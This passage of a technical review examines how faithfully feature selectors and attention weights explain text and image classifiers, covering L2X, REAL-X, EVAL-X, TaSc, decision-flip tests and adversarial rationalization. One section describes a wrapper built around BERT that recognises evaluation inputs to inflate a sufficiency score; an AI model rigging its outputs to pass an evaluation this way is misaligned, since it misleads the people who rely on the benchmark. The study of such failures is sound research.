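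| Method | IMDB | Yelp | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 89.2% | 88.2% | 91.4% | 77.3% |
| L2X given the prediction | 48.8% | 77.8% | 94.9% | 85.3% |
| L2X given the prediction, with pretraining | 97.1% | 99.0% | 66.3% | 89.4% |
| L2X given the prediction, with weighting | 94.3% | 87.7% | 99.8% | 95.4% |
| AIL | 98.5% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 97.8% |

Giving the selector the prediction lowered the IMDB score by 40 points, to about what a constant answer would get. In the example that Bai and colleagues give, this selector tended to choose common words such as "and", or rare words that the software had merged into a single "unknown" token. The predictor trained alongside the selector could learn which of these words stood for which label, but the original classifier had never learned this, so it could not predict the label from them. Post-hoc accuracy can therefore expose a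 combinatorial shortcut, as long as it is measured with the original classifier.

The second row is the fair baseline for the two remedies, since all three had the prediction. Against it, weighting helped on all four datasets, by 5 to 46 points, and pretraining helped on three. A comparison with plain L2X is harder to interpret because both the remedy and access to the prediction change, and Bai and colleagues report neither remedy without the prediction.

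Bai and colleagues attribute pretraining's poor result on MNIST to the difficulty of learning from a few random pixels. They think Fashion-MNIST is easier because clothes line up better across images than digits do. The number of pixels shown probably mattered too. Suppose 30 of the 784 pixels distinguish a 3 from an 8. Then 37% of random masks that show 25 pixels will miss all 30, compared with 7% of masks that show 64. Weighting avoids this problem because it trains on the selector's own masks, which can concentrate on the useful part of the image.

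On Yelp, weighting scored half a point less than plain L2X. Bai and colleagues give no specific reason, and they report no figure for the variation between runs, so the difference may be noise. But pretraining reached 99.0% on the same reviews, which shows that much better selections were possible. Part of the explanation is that weighting had to repair a version of L2X that scored only 77.8%. The selector may also have used a code that weighting can't remove. Bai and colleagues noticed that even plain L2X often selected padding tokens and words like "a" on Yelp. They suggest that the selector can more easily capture the overall meaning of a short review, and so encode it. Weighting would not remove a code that selects "a" for one label and "the" for the other, or one that uses completely different masks for the two labels. A selector that can infer the prediction could produce such masks.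 These are guesses that the experiment did not test.

AIL did better than both remedies on every dataset except MNIST, where weighting did slightly better. Bai and colleagues object that adversarial training can favor redundant selections. Suppose that "superb" and "excellent" always occur together in a set of reviews, as do "moving" and "tender", and that the first pair is the stronger evidence. The most informative two-word selection has one word from each pair. But AIL is also trained to leave little evidence in the unselected words, so it may select both "superb" and "excellent". Post-hoc accuracy often wouldn't reveal this fault, since the stronger pair may be enough to keep the prediction unchanged.

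### Inputs the classifier never trained on

A review reduced to ten words among hundreds of padding tokens is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. If the prediction changes, the selection may have missed something important, or the classifier may be responding strangely to the padding. Jethani and colleagues criticise post-hoc accuracy for this reason.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* shows how poorly such a score can reflect the quality of an explanation. It uses a related measure, sufficiency, which is the classifier's confidence in its prediction given only the highlighted words, minus its confidence given the full text. The experiment put a wrapper around a BERT classifier of film reviews. A second network learned to recognise when the input was only highlighted words and which prediction they came from. For such inputs, the wrapper returned that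 prediction with complete confidence. It passed full reviews to the original classifier, whose F1 score stayed at 92.4.

With the wrapper, the sufficiency of randomly highlighted words rose from −0.06 to 0.12. Without it, attention scored −0.11 and LIME, the best method tested, scored −0.01. Such a wrapper would only be built deliberately, but the sufficiency score depends on how a model treats fragments of text, which ordinary use never tests.

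One response is to train a new model on masked inputs, so that they are familiar to it. Hooker and colleagues proposed this in 2019 as ROAR ("remove and retrain"). ROAR deletes an explanation's top-ranked features from both the training and the test data, then trains a new model on what remains. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better explanation. A companion test retrains on only the top-ranked features.

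Retraining solves the first problem but brings back the shortcut, because the new model learns from masks the selector produced. It can therefore learn the selector's code, just as a jointly trained predictor does. L2X's one-pixel digit predictor is in effect such a model.

The version that deletes features has a different weakness, which Puli and colleagues demonstrate with their three coin flips and the selector that shows only the coin the label copies. After ROAR deletes that coin, the other two contain no information about the label, so the new model can only guess. The selection therefore gets the best possible score even though it never includes c, which determines whether the label copies a or b.

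Masks can carry information even when nobody trained a selector and a predictor together. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) retrained models on masked inputs from artificial datasets with known logical rules, and concluded from their accuracy that the masks themselves must hold some of the information. Masks from established methods such as Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP rarely encoded information this way for simple rules, but did so consistently when the rule was an exclusive "or", which requires exactly one of two conditions to hold.

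EVAL-X, the evaluator that Jethani and colleagues train on random masks, avoids both problems. It learns to handle missing features but can't learn any selector's code, because the masks are random. It is trained to predict the true label, so its scores measure how well the selected features predict the label in the data, whereas post-hoc accuracy measures whether the features preserve a particular model's answer. Puli and colleagues point out that the same mathematics applies to explaining a model if the model's outputs replace the labels.

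### Digits and chest X-rays

Jethani and colleagues compared REAL-X with three jointly trained selectors on all ten MNIST digits. A model given whole images classified 97.8% of them correctly. For each method, they used the setting that selected the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within 5% of that figure.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
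| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |

The rule for choosing settings favoured the most compact code, so the one-pixel result for L2X doesn't show how L2X would perform with more pixels. REAL-X may also have shown more pixels than BASE-X and INVASE, because its penalty per pixel was half of theirs.

The smaller drops have other possible causes. INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit, so its selections had little room to encode the label. If the selections had been identical, a perfect judge would have matched the 93.1%. Either small differences between them encoded the label, or EVAL-X made poor estimates for such masks. REAL-X lost seven points although its own predictor also trained only on random masks. Its selector had probably learned to exploit errors in that predictor that a separately trained judge would not share.

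The second test used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half from patients with an enlarged heart. A doctor can diagnose this condition by comparing the widths of the heart and chest, so a useful selection should mark the edges of both. The selectors chose blocks of pixels. A model given the whole image was 78.0% accurate. L2X reached 75.0% with its own predictor but 54.0% under EVAL-X, while BASE-X fell from 74.3% to 51.7%. INVASE scored 52.3% under EVAL-X. REAL-X did better than all three and selected blocks around the edges of the heart.

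Two radiologists then ranked the four methods' selections for 50 test images by whether the selected areas gave enough information for the diagnosis. The methods appeared in random order, and ties were allowed. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is the best possible. BASE-X averaged 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57.

This is good evidence that REAL-X found medically useful areas. But it is a test of plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish from faithfulness. A radiologist can judge whether an area would support a diagnosis, but not whether a particular network relied on it.

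REAL-X looks weaker beside methods that Jethani and colleagues did not include. Oosterhuis and colleagues compared it with a concrete autoencoder, which selects the same pixels for every image, so its selection can't encode anything about a particular image. They also tested their own method, SUWR, which starts with everything hidden and reveals features in steps. At each step, it uses only the visible features to decide what to reveal next or whether to stop, so the selection can't leak information about hidden features.

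REAL-X was less accurate than both methods on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Oosterhuis and colleagues suspect that leakage makes it overfit and that the noise in its training also hurts. SUWR also beat REAL-X on three artificial datasets with a branching feature, like those Jethani and colleagues used. Its AUROC was 0.810, 0.816 and 0.896, against 0.748, 0.774 and 0.842 for REAL-X. Random masks therefore protect against one kind of code, but they are not the most accurate way to select features. SUWR's drawbacks are that it must run its selector at every step and make its first choice blindly.

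### A judge that resembles REAL-X

REAL-X trains its predictor on the same kind of random masks as EVAL-X, the model that scores the selections. REAL-X's selector is therefore trained to do well on a near copy of EVAL-X, which could explain its lead.

The best reply comes from the 2,048 models that Jethani and colleagues trained separately on the subsets of eleven features. Each model always received the same features, so it never trained on random masks and couldn't learn a code. With these models, REAL-X still had the highest AUROC on all three datasets, at 0.798, 0.807 and 0.876, compared with 0.773, 0.788 and 0.870 for the best of the other methods, though its lead on the third was small. Training a model for every subset of an X-ray's pixels is infeasible, so for the X-rays the radiologists' ranking is the only judgment that doesn't depend on random masks.

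A more serious limitation is that EVAL-X doesn't always rank a revealing explanation above one that hides something. Puli and colleagues tested this with the images in which a colour determines which of two animal pictures sets the label. They scored selections by the average log-probability of the label, where guessing gives −0.69 and higher is better. They also used a stricter measure, STRIPE-X, which takes the EVAL-X score and subtracts 20 times the information that the choice of patches gives about the label beyond what the visible patches reveal.

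| Selected patches | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|
| The colour and the deciding animal | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| The deciding animal only | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| The lower animal in every image | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| A patch whose position encodes the label | −0.69 | −5.95 |

EVAL-X correctly scores the position code no better than a guess and gives the complete selection the highest score. But it scores the deciding animal alone above a fixed patch, even though only the selection of the animal omits a feature that influenced the selection. REAL-X produces this kind of selection when it is limited to one patch, so its high EVAL-X scores can't rule out such omissions.

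STRIPE-X reverses that order, which isn't obviously an improvement. With a large enough penalty, it ranks every selection that doesn't encode above every selection that does. A patch of empty background, shown for every image, would then rank above the animal that determined the label. STRIPE-X also needs another model to estimate the penalty, and Puli and colleagues warn that errors in this estimate can distort the ranking. STRIPE-X seems more useful for detecting hidden information than for measuring overall quality.

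### Selectors that know the prediction

The remedies in the four-dataset comparison had access to the classifier's prediction when they selected features. Post-hoc accuracy is higher when the selected features preserve that prediction, so a remedy can score well by leaving out evidence against it. Suppose the classifier gives a mixed review a 52% probability of being positive. A selector with access to that prediction might keep only "superb" and leave out "dreadful". The classifier would again predict "positive", now with 95% confidence, and the selection would count as a success.

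Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, analyse this problem in class-dependent methods, which produce a different explanation for each class. The danger is greatest if the method receives the true label. In their example, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital, and the discharge summary contains the phrase "denies chest pain". An explanation that omits "denies" could make the chance look like 80%. They prove that explanations built with the true label can predict it better than the full input does, which is impossible without leakage.

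Using the predicted label is safer. The prediction depends only on the input, so it gives the selector no information beyond the input. On average, explanations selected this way can't predict the true label better than the full input can. But in individual cases, they can make the predicted class look more likely than it is.

One of the examples from Bai and colleagues may be such a case. A reviewer disliked a violent Australian film of *Macbeth*, but the classifier labelled the review positive. Plain L2X selected words that included "a vacant effort", and the classifier switched to "negative" when it received only those words. The versions of L2X that were given the original prediction selected words that kept it positive. These selections are more consistent with the classifier, as Bai and colleagues say, but a reader who saw only the favourable words would not learn how much evidence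 supported a negative label.

The best defence of the four-dataset results is that the version of L2X without either remedy also knew the prediction, so knowing it can't explain why pretraining raised the IMDB score from 48.8% to 97.1%. The increase is evidence that the selector stopped using a private code and began choosing words that the classifier responds to, but not that those words represent the review fairly. One-sided evidence can also be what a user wants. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath mention chemists who want to know which parts of a molecule make it more likely to stop bacteria from growing.

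They instead choose features that preserve the whole distribution of probabilities, so that a 52% prediction stays close to 52%. They call such methods distribution-aware and count REAL-X among them. To compare the two approaches, they revealed the features gradually, from none to all, starting with the highest-ranked. They then averaged the log-probability that a judge model, trained on random masks, assigned to the true label.

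Distribution-aware methods scored best on heart recordings and retinal photographs. On the recordings, REAL-X narrowly led with −0.068, against −0.069 for the class-dependent method Grad-CAM. On the photographs, it scored −1.879, well below the best score of −1.400. On hospital discharge summaries, the best class-dependent methods scored −0.614 and the best distribution-aware method −0.618, with overlapping confidence intervals, so the theoretical advantage of distribution-aware methods made no measurable difference for text.

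### From selectors to attention layers

These tests evaluated feature selectors, not attention weights inside a classifier. In the four-dataset comparison, L2X explained convolutional networks that had no attention layer. In the digit and X-ray tests, the selectors picked features to predict the labels in the data. Random masks and reweighting helped such selectors, but they may not make the soft weights of a BiLSTM or a transformer more faithful.

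Neither Bai and colleagues nor the two papers on REAL-X and class-dependent methods report a test of random-mask pretraining on a transformer's self-attention. The closest is the experiment on discharge summaries, which used a version of BERT as the classifier. REAL-X failed to train there with any of the five penalties that Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath tried, and they suggest that its method of estimating gradients needs more tuning. Random masking probably didn't cause the failure, because the judge in the same experiment was also trained on randomly masked text and performed as well as the original classifier on full summaries. Even if REAL-X had trained successfully, it would have selected input words without changing BERT's own attention weights.

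Applying the pretraining recipe to self-attention would also require choosing whether to randomise the attention layers one at a time or all at once, a choice that Bai and colleagues never had to make. They freeze the layers after the attention layer and then train the attention. In a twelve-layer transformer, the second layer's attention comes after the first layer's, so the recipe would require both freezing it and training it. Randomising one layer at a time would leave the others free to develop a code, while randomising all of them at once would disrupt the mixing of tokens that the later layers need to learn anything about the text.

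## Tests that remove the highest-weighted tokens

A test can delete the selected words, rather than keep only those words, and check whether the prediction changes. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) proposes a remedy called Task-Scaling (TaSc), which gives each word in the vocabulary a learned score, and evaluates it with such tests. The tests were applied to attention inside classifiers, where there is little evidence about random masks and reweighting.

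### A context-free score for each word

Ordinary attention represents a text as c = Σ hᵢαᵢ, where hᵢ is the encoded vector of token i and αᵢ is its attention weight. TaSc adds a third factor:

c = Σ hᵢ αᵢ s(xᵢ)

The score s depends only on the word xᵢ, so "superb" has the same score in every review. Chrysostomou and Aletras wanted to bypass context because attention weights apply to encoded vectors, which also reflect the surrounding words. They modeled the score on the bag-of-words classifier, which assigns one fixed weight to each word and is easy to interpret. If training gives "The" a score near zero, the vector for "The" contributes little even when the encoder has copied information about "superb" into it.

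All three variants compute s from the word's embedding e, a list of 300 numbers that stays fixed during training.

- The linear variant learns one number u per word, multiplies the embedding by it and adds up the entries: s = u(e₁ + … + e₃₀₀).
- The feature-wise variant learns a separate number for each entry: s = u₁e₁ + … + u₃₀₀e₃₀₀.
- The convolutional variant starts from the linear variant's scaled embedding, applies 15 filters that all words share, and adds up the results. Each filter covers only one word at a time, which keeps the score free of context.

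With a vocabulary of 13,686 words, the linear variant adds 13,686 parameters and the feature-wise variant about 4.1 million. Since the embeddings are fixed, both can give a word practically any score, so the extra parameters affect only how training reaches that score.

TaSc targets mixing by the encoder but doesn't rule out a combinatorial shortcut. A token's score is the same in every review, so the scores can't signal a particular review's label, but attention still can by shifting weight between "The" and the full stop. TaSc doesn't remove a dataset correlation either, since the score for "Lindqvist" will probably reflect the name's signed frequency, just as its embedding did in the theory of Wu and colleagues.

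### Two ways to count decision flips

A decision flip is a change in the predicted class after tokens are removed. Chrysostomou and Aletras used two measures, and the survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) still presents both as tests of faithfulness.

The first test measures the percentage of test predictions that flip when the highest-ranked token is deleted, and a higher figure is better. The second deletes tokens in order of rank until the prediction flips and records the share of the text deleted by then, and a lower figure is better. If deleting "superb" alone flips the prediction for the Lindqvist review to negative, the share is one token in seven, or .14.

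Both measures delete the token from the text and run the whole classifier again, whereas Serrano and Smith zeroed attention weights after encoding. The difference matters for detecting shortcuts. Suppose a classifier signals a positive label by putting its weight on the first word of the review. If that word is deleted, attention can move to the new first word and leave the prediction unchanged, which correctly counts against the heatmap. Zeroing the weight would disrupt this signal and could flip the prediction, making a useless word look important.

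Flips are a coarse measure, though, because a fall in confidence from 99% to 51% doesn't count. A review that contains both "superb" and "excellent" may also stay positive when either word is deleted. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that flip-based scores can therefore favour different explanations from scores based on changes in probability. Deleting words also creates unfamiliar inputs, just as keeping only a few words does.

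### What scaling changed

The experiments used five two-class datasets: SST and IMDB film reviews, tweets about adverse drug reactions (ADR), AG news articles, and hospital discharge summaries from the MIMIC database. The five encoders were a BiLSTM and a GRU, which are similar recurrent networks; a convolutional network that combines short runs of words; a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that processes each token separately; and BERT with an extra attention layer on top. Chrysostomou and Aletras trained each combination three times with two kinds of attention, tanh and dot-product, which differ in how they score the encoded vectors. Scaling had little effect on accuracy overall.

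The tests ranked tokens in three ways: by raw attention weight, by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to that weight, and by the product of the two. The table shows the averages before and after linear scaling.

| Ranking | Attention type | Flips from deleting the top token | Share deleted before a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | tanh | 8.4% → 7.3% | .44 → .39 |
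| Raw attention | dot-product | 5.4% → 4.3% | .60 → .52 |
| Gradient | tanh | 8.2% → 10.2% | .36 → .21 |
| Gradient | dot-product | 6.9% → 10.9% | .42 → .22 |
| Attention × gradient | tanh | 11.7% → 14.0% | .32 → .17 |
| Attention × gradient | dot-product | 8.2% → 11.8% | .41 → .21 |

Attention × gradient improved most with encoders that mix tokens. The share of tokens deleted before the prediction flipped fell from .43 to .16 with a GRU and from .52 to .29 with BERT. It fell only from .17 to .15 with the MLP, which doesn't mix tokens. This pattern fits the reason for bypassing context.

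On the discharge summaries, Chrysostomou and Aletras report that flipping a prediction required removing 44 tokens on average with linear scaling, compared with 220 without it. These figures match the average fractions of tokens removed, .02 and .10, multiplied by the average length of 2,180 words. They are approximate, partly because BERT received only 512 word pieces from each summary. Raw attention improved much less on this dataset, from .28 to .24, or from about 610 tokens to 520.

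For raw attention, the two measures gave conflicting results. Scaling reduced the share of tokens needed for a flip, but deleting the top token caused fewer flips. All three variants had this effect with both kinds of attention. Some individual encoders and datasets were exceptions. With BERT, flips rose from 4.8% to 6.2% under linear scaling, and on the tweets they rose from 4.5% to 5.8%.

Such conflicts are common. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of three standard measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the choice of measure should depend on what the explanation is meant to show about the model. Readers of a heatmap usually assume that the darkest word mattered most. The top-token test is the more relevant of the two for checking that assumption,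 and scaling usually made raw attention do worse on it.

### Why the gradient includes the score and the weight does not

Let z be the output layer's score for the predicted class relative to the other class, with weights w and a constant b:

z = w·c + b = b + Σ αᵢ s(xᵢ) (w·hᵢ)

Each token's contribution is a product of three factors. The derivative with respect to one attention weight, holding the other weights fixed, is

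∂z/∂αᵢ = s(xᵢ) (w·hᵢ).

Multiplying this by αᵢ gives αᵢ s(xᵢ) (w·hᵢ), which is exactly what token i contributes to z. Chrysostomou and Aletras took the gradient of the probability rather than of z. In a two-class task, this multiplies the gradients of all tokens in a text by the same positive number, so their order stays the same.

Suppose "film" has an attention weight of 0.40 and a score of 0.1, while "superb" has a weight of 0.20 and a score of 1.5. If w·h is 2 for both, "film" contributes 0.08 and "superb" contributes 0.60. Attention × gradient correctly ranks "superb" first, even though "film" has the higher raw attention weight.

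The division of importance between α and s is also partly arbitrary. Suppose we double the exponential of the attention score for "film" and halve its s. The two changes cancel in the product, but the softmax total also changes, which divides every token's contribution in a text by the same positive number. If b is zero, no prediction changes class, yet "film" now has a higher attention weight in every review where it appears with other words. Raw attention in a scaled classifier can therefore change considerably without any change in the decisions it is supposed to explain.

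This makes the contrary result unsurprising, although it doesn't prove that raw attention had to get worse. Chrysostomou and Aletras tested three rankings, but not a ranking by α·s, which would help to show how much of the missing information is in the score. Their results support showing readers the product of attention and gradient, but give little support for showing the attention weights alone, scaled or not.

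### An easier model to flip?

A scaled classifier has different parameters from an unscaled one and may use the text differently. If its prediction flips after fewer deletions, this could mean that the explanation has become more accurate or that the model now depends on fewer words.

Results for explanations that don't use attention can help separate these possibilities. Chrysostomou and Aletras tested three such explanations in an appendix. Input × gradient multiplies each word's embedding by its gradient. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Word omission deletes each word on its own and ranks the words by how much the predicted class's probability falls. The table shows the share of tokens deleted before the prediction flips with tanh attention, averaged over the 25 combinations of dataset and encoder.

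| Ranking | Without scaling | With linear scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | .44 | .39 |
| Attention × gradient | .32 | .17 |
| Integrated gradients | .35 | .20 |
| Input × gradient | .41 | .23 |
| Word omission | .42 | .38 |

Scaling improved integrated gradients, the closest competitor, as much as it improved attention × gradient. The gap between the two was about .03 both before and after scaling. It is more likely that scaling changed the classifier in a way that helped gradient-based explanations in general, not just attention. This also weakens one of the main results of Chrysostomou and Aletras, that attention × gradient beat the three other methods in 40 of 50 cases. That comparison used scaled models for attention and unscaled models for the other methods.

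A model that flips more easily needs fewer deletions even with a poor ranking, which would also explain why raw attention could improve on one measure and worsen on the other. But this can't be the whole explanation, because on the discharge summaries word omission needed *more* deletions after scaling in nine of ten cases, for example .46 instead of .20 with a GRU and tanh attention. Perhaps the effect of deleting one word from a text of 2,000 is a poor guide to which words matter together.

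Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, use a small example to show why removal scores can mislead when comparing two models. One model adds up four features with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other uses weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. If every feature is present, both models output 1. Ranking the features by weight is a perfect explanation of either model. Yet if the class changes once the output falls below 0.5, it takes two deletions to change the first model's decision and only one to change the second's. Edin and colleagues studied the average change in a model's output rather than decision flips, but they suspect that flips have the same flaw.

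Their remedy is to find the best and worst removal orders for each model and place the explanation's score between them. In tests on twelve transformer classifiers, this often changed which model seemed to have the most faithful explanations, but it rarely changed the ranking of explanations for the same model. The TaSc result that attention × gradient beats raw attention is therefore better supported than the result that scaling makes either of them more faithful. The TaSc results also lack a simple first check, which is to delete tokens in random order for both the scaled and the unscaled models.

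### Other ways to tie attention to words

TaSc leaves the encoder unchanged, but two studies from 2020 modified it so that each encoded vector would contain more information about its own word.

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, suspected that training does not push classifiers to preserve the identity of individual words, since it rewards only the correct label. They tried appending each word's embedding to its encoded vector, adding the two, and penalising the squared distance between them, which they call tying. They also trained the encoder on a second task, predicting randomly masked words.

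One test kept every token but replaced the trained attention weights with equal or shuffled ones and measured the fall in F1 score. On IMDB with tanh attention, shuffling lowered F1 by 13.4 points for the ordinary BiLSTM and 43.3 for the tied one, although their scores with the trained weights were nearly the same (88.3 and 87.1). The attention weights clearly mattered more after tying. But a combinatorial shortcut would also make a model sensitive to shuffling, so the test can't show that the weights fall on label-relevant words.

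In a second, more direct test, Tutek and Šnajder calculated the prediction the classifier would make if all the attention were on one token, much like the lexical probe of Snell and colleagues. In the ordinary model, most tokens in an example review gave nearly the same prediction as the whole review, because the encoder had spread the evidence across tokens. With tying, neutral words gave predictions closer to 50%. The benefit of tying seemed to shrink in deeper networks. With three BiLSTM layers, shuffling lowered the tied IMDB model's score by only 21.3 points. Tutek and Šnajder call their tests of deeper networks preliminary.

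In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) measured the similarity of the encoded vectors in a text by their conicity, the average cosine similarity between each vector and the mean of them all. If every vector points in the same direction, changing the attention weights can hardly change the result. Ordinary LSTM encoders had conicities between 0.43 and 0.77. The Diversity LSTM adds a penalty for conicity to the training objective, and the Orthogonal LSTM removes from each vector its component along the mean of the previous vectors. On IMDB, the penalty reduced conicity from 0.69 to 0.08, while accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%. On questions about CNN news articles, accuracy fell by five points.

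The modified models also needed fewer removals before their decisions flipped, and the Diversity LSTM moved attention away from punctuation. On Yelp reviews, punctuation makes up 11.0% of the tokens but received 28.6% of the ordinary model's attention, compared with 3.1% of the Diversity LSTM's. However, Mohankumar and colleagues removed encoded vectors, not words. Vectors can differ from one another and still contain information from other words, so a flip after few removals shows that attention ranks the vectors well, but not necessarily the words in the heatmap. Tying addresses this problem more directly.

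### Removal tests on transformers

Only the researchers who proposed TaSc seem to have reported decision-flip results for it, but other studies have run related tests on transformers. In a second paper, *Enjoy the Salience*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) trained BERT and two similar models with a penalty that pulls attention in the last layer towards words that TextRank rates highly. TextRank is an older keyword-extraction method that doesn't use the labels.

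The penalty reduced the share of tokens deleted before the prediction flipped in 19 of 20 comparisons. The share rose only for raw attention on AG news, from .43 to .53. Averaged over the five datasets, raw attention improved from .41 to .33. But input × gradient, which doesn't use the attention weights, also improved, from .53 to .48, so here too part of the improvement may come from changes to the model rather than better attention weights. Edin and colleagues question the comparisons between models in eleven papers, including this one. *B-cos LM* (2025), which modifies transformers to make their explanations more faithful, also compares modified models with ordinary ones, but it adds a test that deletes nothing.

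In *Reading Why*, Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak (2026) trained small transformers to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then deleted each token in turn to find how often at least one single-token deletion changed the answer. This check, which the TaSc experiments lacked, sets the highest score that any method of picking one token could reach on each model. For an ordinary softmax transformer, that ceiling was 55%. Deleting the token with the most attention changed 34% of answers, deleting the token with the highest attention × gradient changed 40%, and deleting a random token changed 5–6%. Raw attention was therefore informative, but it found a decisive token in only about three-fifths of the cases where one existed.

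The ceiling also showed that one model was easier to flip. A classifier that averages word embeddings, without attention, changed 43% of its answers when it lost the top token by input × gradient. A transformer designed with a built-in explanation changed about as many, 44%, when it lost that explanation's top token. But the averaging classifier's ceiling was 61%, against 53% for the transformer, so input × gradient found a smaller proportion of the decisive tokens than the built-in explanation did.

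In large language models, raw attention also leaves out factors that determine a token's influence. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, start from the fact that each attention head adds up weighted vectors, called value vectors. They define a token's contribution to the output of an attention layer as

attention weight × relative length of the value vector × cosine similarity to the output.

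The last two factors have much the same role as s(xᵢ)(w·hᵢ) in TaSc, because a token with a high attention weight contributes little if its vector is short or points in an unhelpful direction. The researchers tested the formula on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They zeroed the value vectors of the highest-ranked tokens in every layer and measured how much worse each model predicted text. The full formula gave the best ranking and raw attention gave the worst. Adding the cosine term produced the largest improvement. In Llama 3.1 8B, attention weights alone accounted for 45% of the variation in contributions among tokens after the first, and for 8% at the first token, which is often an attention sink.

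These comparisons rank tokens within the same model, so they avoid the main problem with comparing scaled and unscaled classifiers. But Cunningham and Muça Cirone removed vectors inside the network and left the words in the text. Because earlier layers have already mixed information from different tokens, a vector's high contribution in a late layer doesn't show that the word at that position influenced the output.

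## Tests against human-marked passages and shifted data

Some studies compare the words a model selects with the passages that readers marked as the reason for the label. Others test whether a model stays accurate on new data in which a misleading correlation no longer holds. Researchers used both kinds of test in 2025 and 2026 to evaluate new ways of steering selectors and attention.

### A full stop that stands for "positive"

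*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) studies rationale models, which consist of a selector and a predictor trained together. The training also penalises selections that miss a target length, such as 10% of a review, or are split into many scattered pieces.

They describe the combinatorial shortcut as a confusion between two probabilities. The predictor should estimate P(Y | Z), the probability of label Y given the visible words Z. Because it learns from the choices of a particular selector g, it estimates P(Y | Z, g) instead. Oosterhuis and colleagues call this discrepancy label leakage. A full stop occurs in positive and negative reviews alike, so P(Y | Z) is 50% for each label. If g selects it only in positive reviews, P(Y | Z, g) is 100% for "positive". In one beer review, which Liu and colleagues say they cherry-picked, the selector chose only a full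 stop and the predictor correctly answered "positive".

Their remedy adds a third network, the attacker, which selects words from each review to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can select the full stop from a negative review. Most negative reviews give the attacker nothing to use against a predictor that relies on words like "superb". The predictor keeps training on the selector's words, but it also learns to give each label a probability of 50% on the attacker's words. Updates to the attacker alternate with updates to the other two networks.

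This may not bring the estimate for the full stop back to 0.5. Suppose the selector shows the full stop in every positive review and the attacker shows it in every negative one. Half of the predictor's examples of a lone full stop then have a target of 1 and half have a target of 0.5, so the predictor learns 0.75. Liu and colleagues use this calculation to show that the predictor will still give a truly positive word at least 0.75 when the attacker finds it in negative reviews, provided the word is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. They offer this as reassurance about mixed reviews, but the same calculation applies to the full stop.

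The remedy can still work, because it changes which words give the lowest loss. If "superb" is 19 times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, its estimate settles at 0.975, and showing it gives a loss of 0.03, compared with 0.29 for the full stop. But in a lukewarm review with no such word, the full stop would still give a lower loss than a neutral word with an estimate of 0.5. Random attention pretraining avoids this problem in principle, since the estimate for the full stop is 0.5 from the start.

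The trained models did better than this worst case. Liu and colleagues call the attacker's success rate against ordinary models "remarkably high", and with the remedy it fell to around 50%, about chance. If the estimate for the full stop had been 0.75, the attacker would have kept succeeding. However, the predictor was trained to favor neither label on this attacker's selections, so a newly trained attacker would be a harder test. A high success rate doesn't prove that a model uses a meaningless code, because a review that praises a beer's appearance may complain about its taste, and the attacker can select the complaint.

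### Overlap with the marked passages

Liu and colleagues mainly judged selections by their overlap with passages that readers had marked. They report an F1 score, which combines the share of selected words that readers marked with the share of marked words that the selector chose. The table shows the results when the selector chose about 10% of each review.

| Reviews | F1, ordinary training | F1, with attacker | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, with attacker |
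|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 | 79.7% | 82.8% |
| Beer aroma | 63.7 | 66.6 | 82.9% | 86.3% |
| Beer palate | 58.7 | 62.0 | 84.7% | 86.6% |
| Hotel location | 47.1 | 51.7 | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Hotel service | 33.5 | 47.1 | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Hotel cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 | 96.0% | 96.5% |

The overlap also improved when the selector chose 20% or 30% of each beer review. Scores in some rows can't reach 100. Readers marked 18.5% of the words in the appearance reviews, so the maximum F1 there for a selector limited to about 10% is just over 70.

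The hotel results show that accuracy is a poor substitute for comparing a model's selections with human-marked passages. On the service reviews, the ordinary model was 97.5% accurate, but its selections overlapped little with the marked passages. The attacker raised the overlap by 13.6 points, while accuracy fell slightly.

The evidence has some weaknesses. All the text experiments used a single random seed, and the ordinary hotel results come from an earlier paper. The marked beer reviews are also lopsided, with 923 positive and only 13 negative for appearance. A selector that chose sensible words in the positive reviews and a full stop in every negative one would score almost as well as one that chose sensible words in both. The marked hotel reviews are almost evenly split between positive and negative, so they are the better test.

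The networks in the table are GRUs. Liu and colleagues also added the attacker to a stronger method, in which the selector and predictor share an encoder. This raised F1 on beer appearance from 50.8 to 57.7 with GRUs and from 26.4 to 33.6 with BERT. The BERT experiments left out the penalty for scattered selections, which may explain part of BERT's lower scores. Even so, the results show that a more powerful encoder doesn't guarantee selections that people would agree with.

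Overlap with human-marked passages measures plausibility. High overlap is also some evidence against a shortcut, because readers don't mark full stops as reasons, so a selector that uses them as a code for the label scores lower. An earlier research group had removed known correlations from this version of the beer data, so a dataset correlation is a less likely cause of the bad selections.

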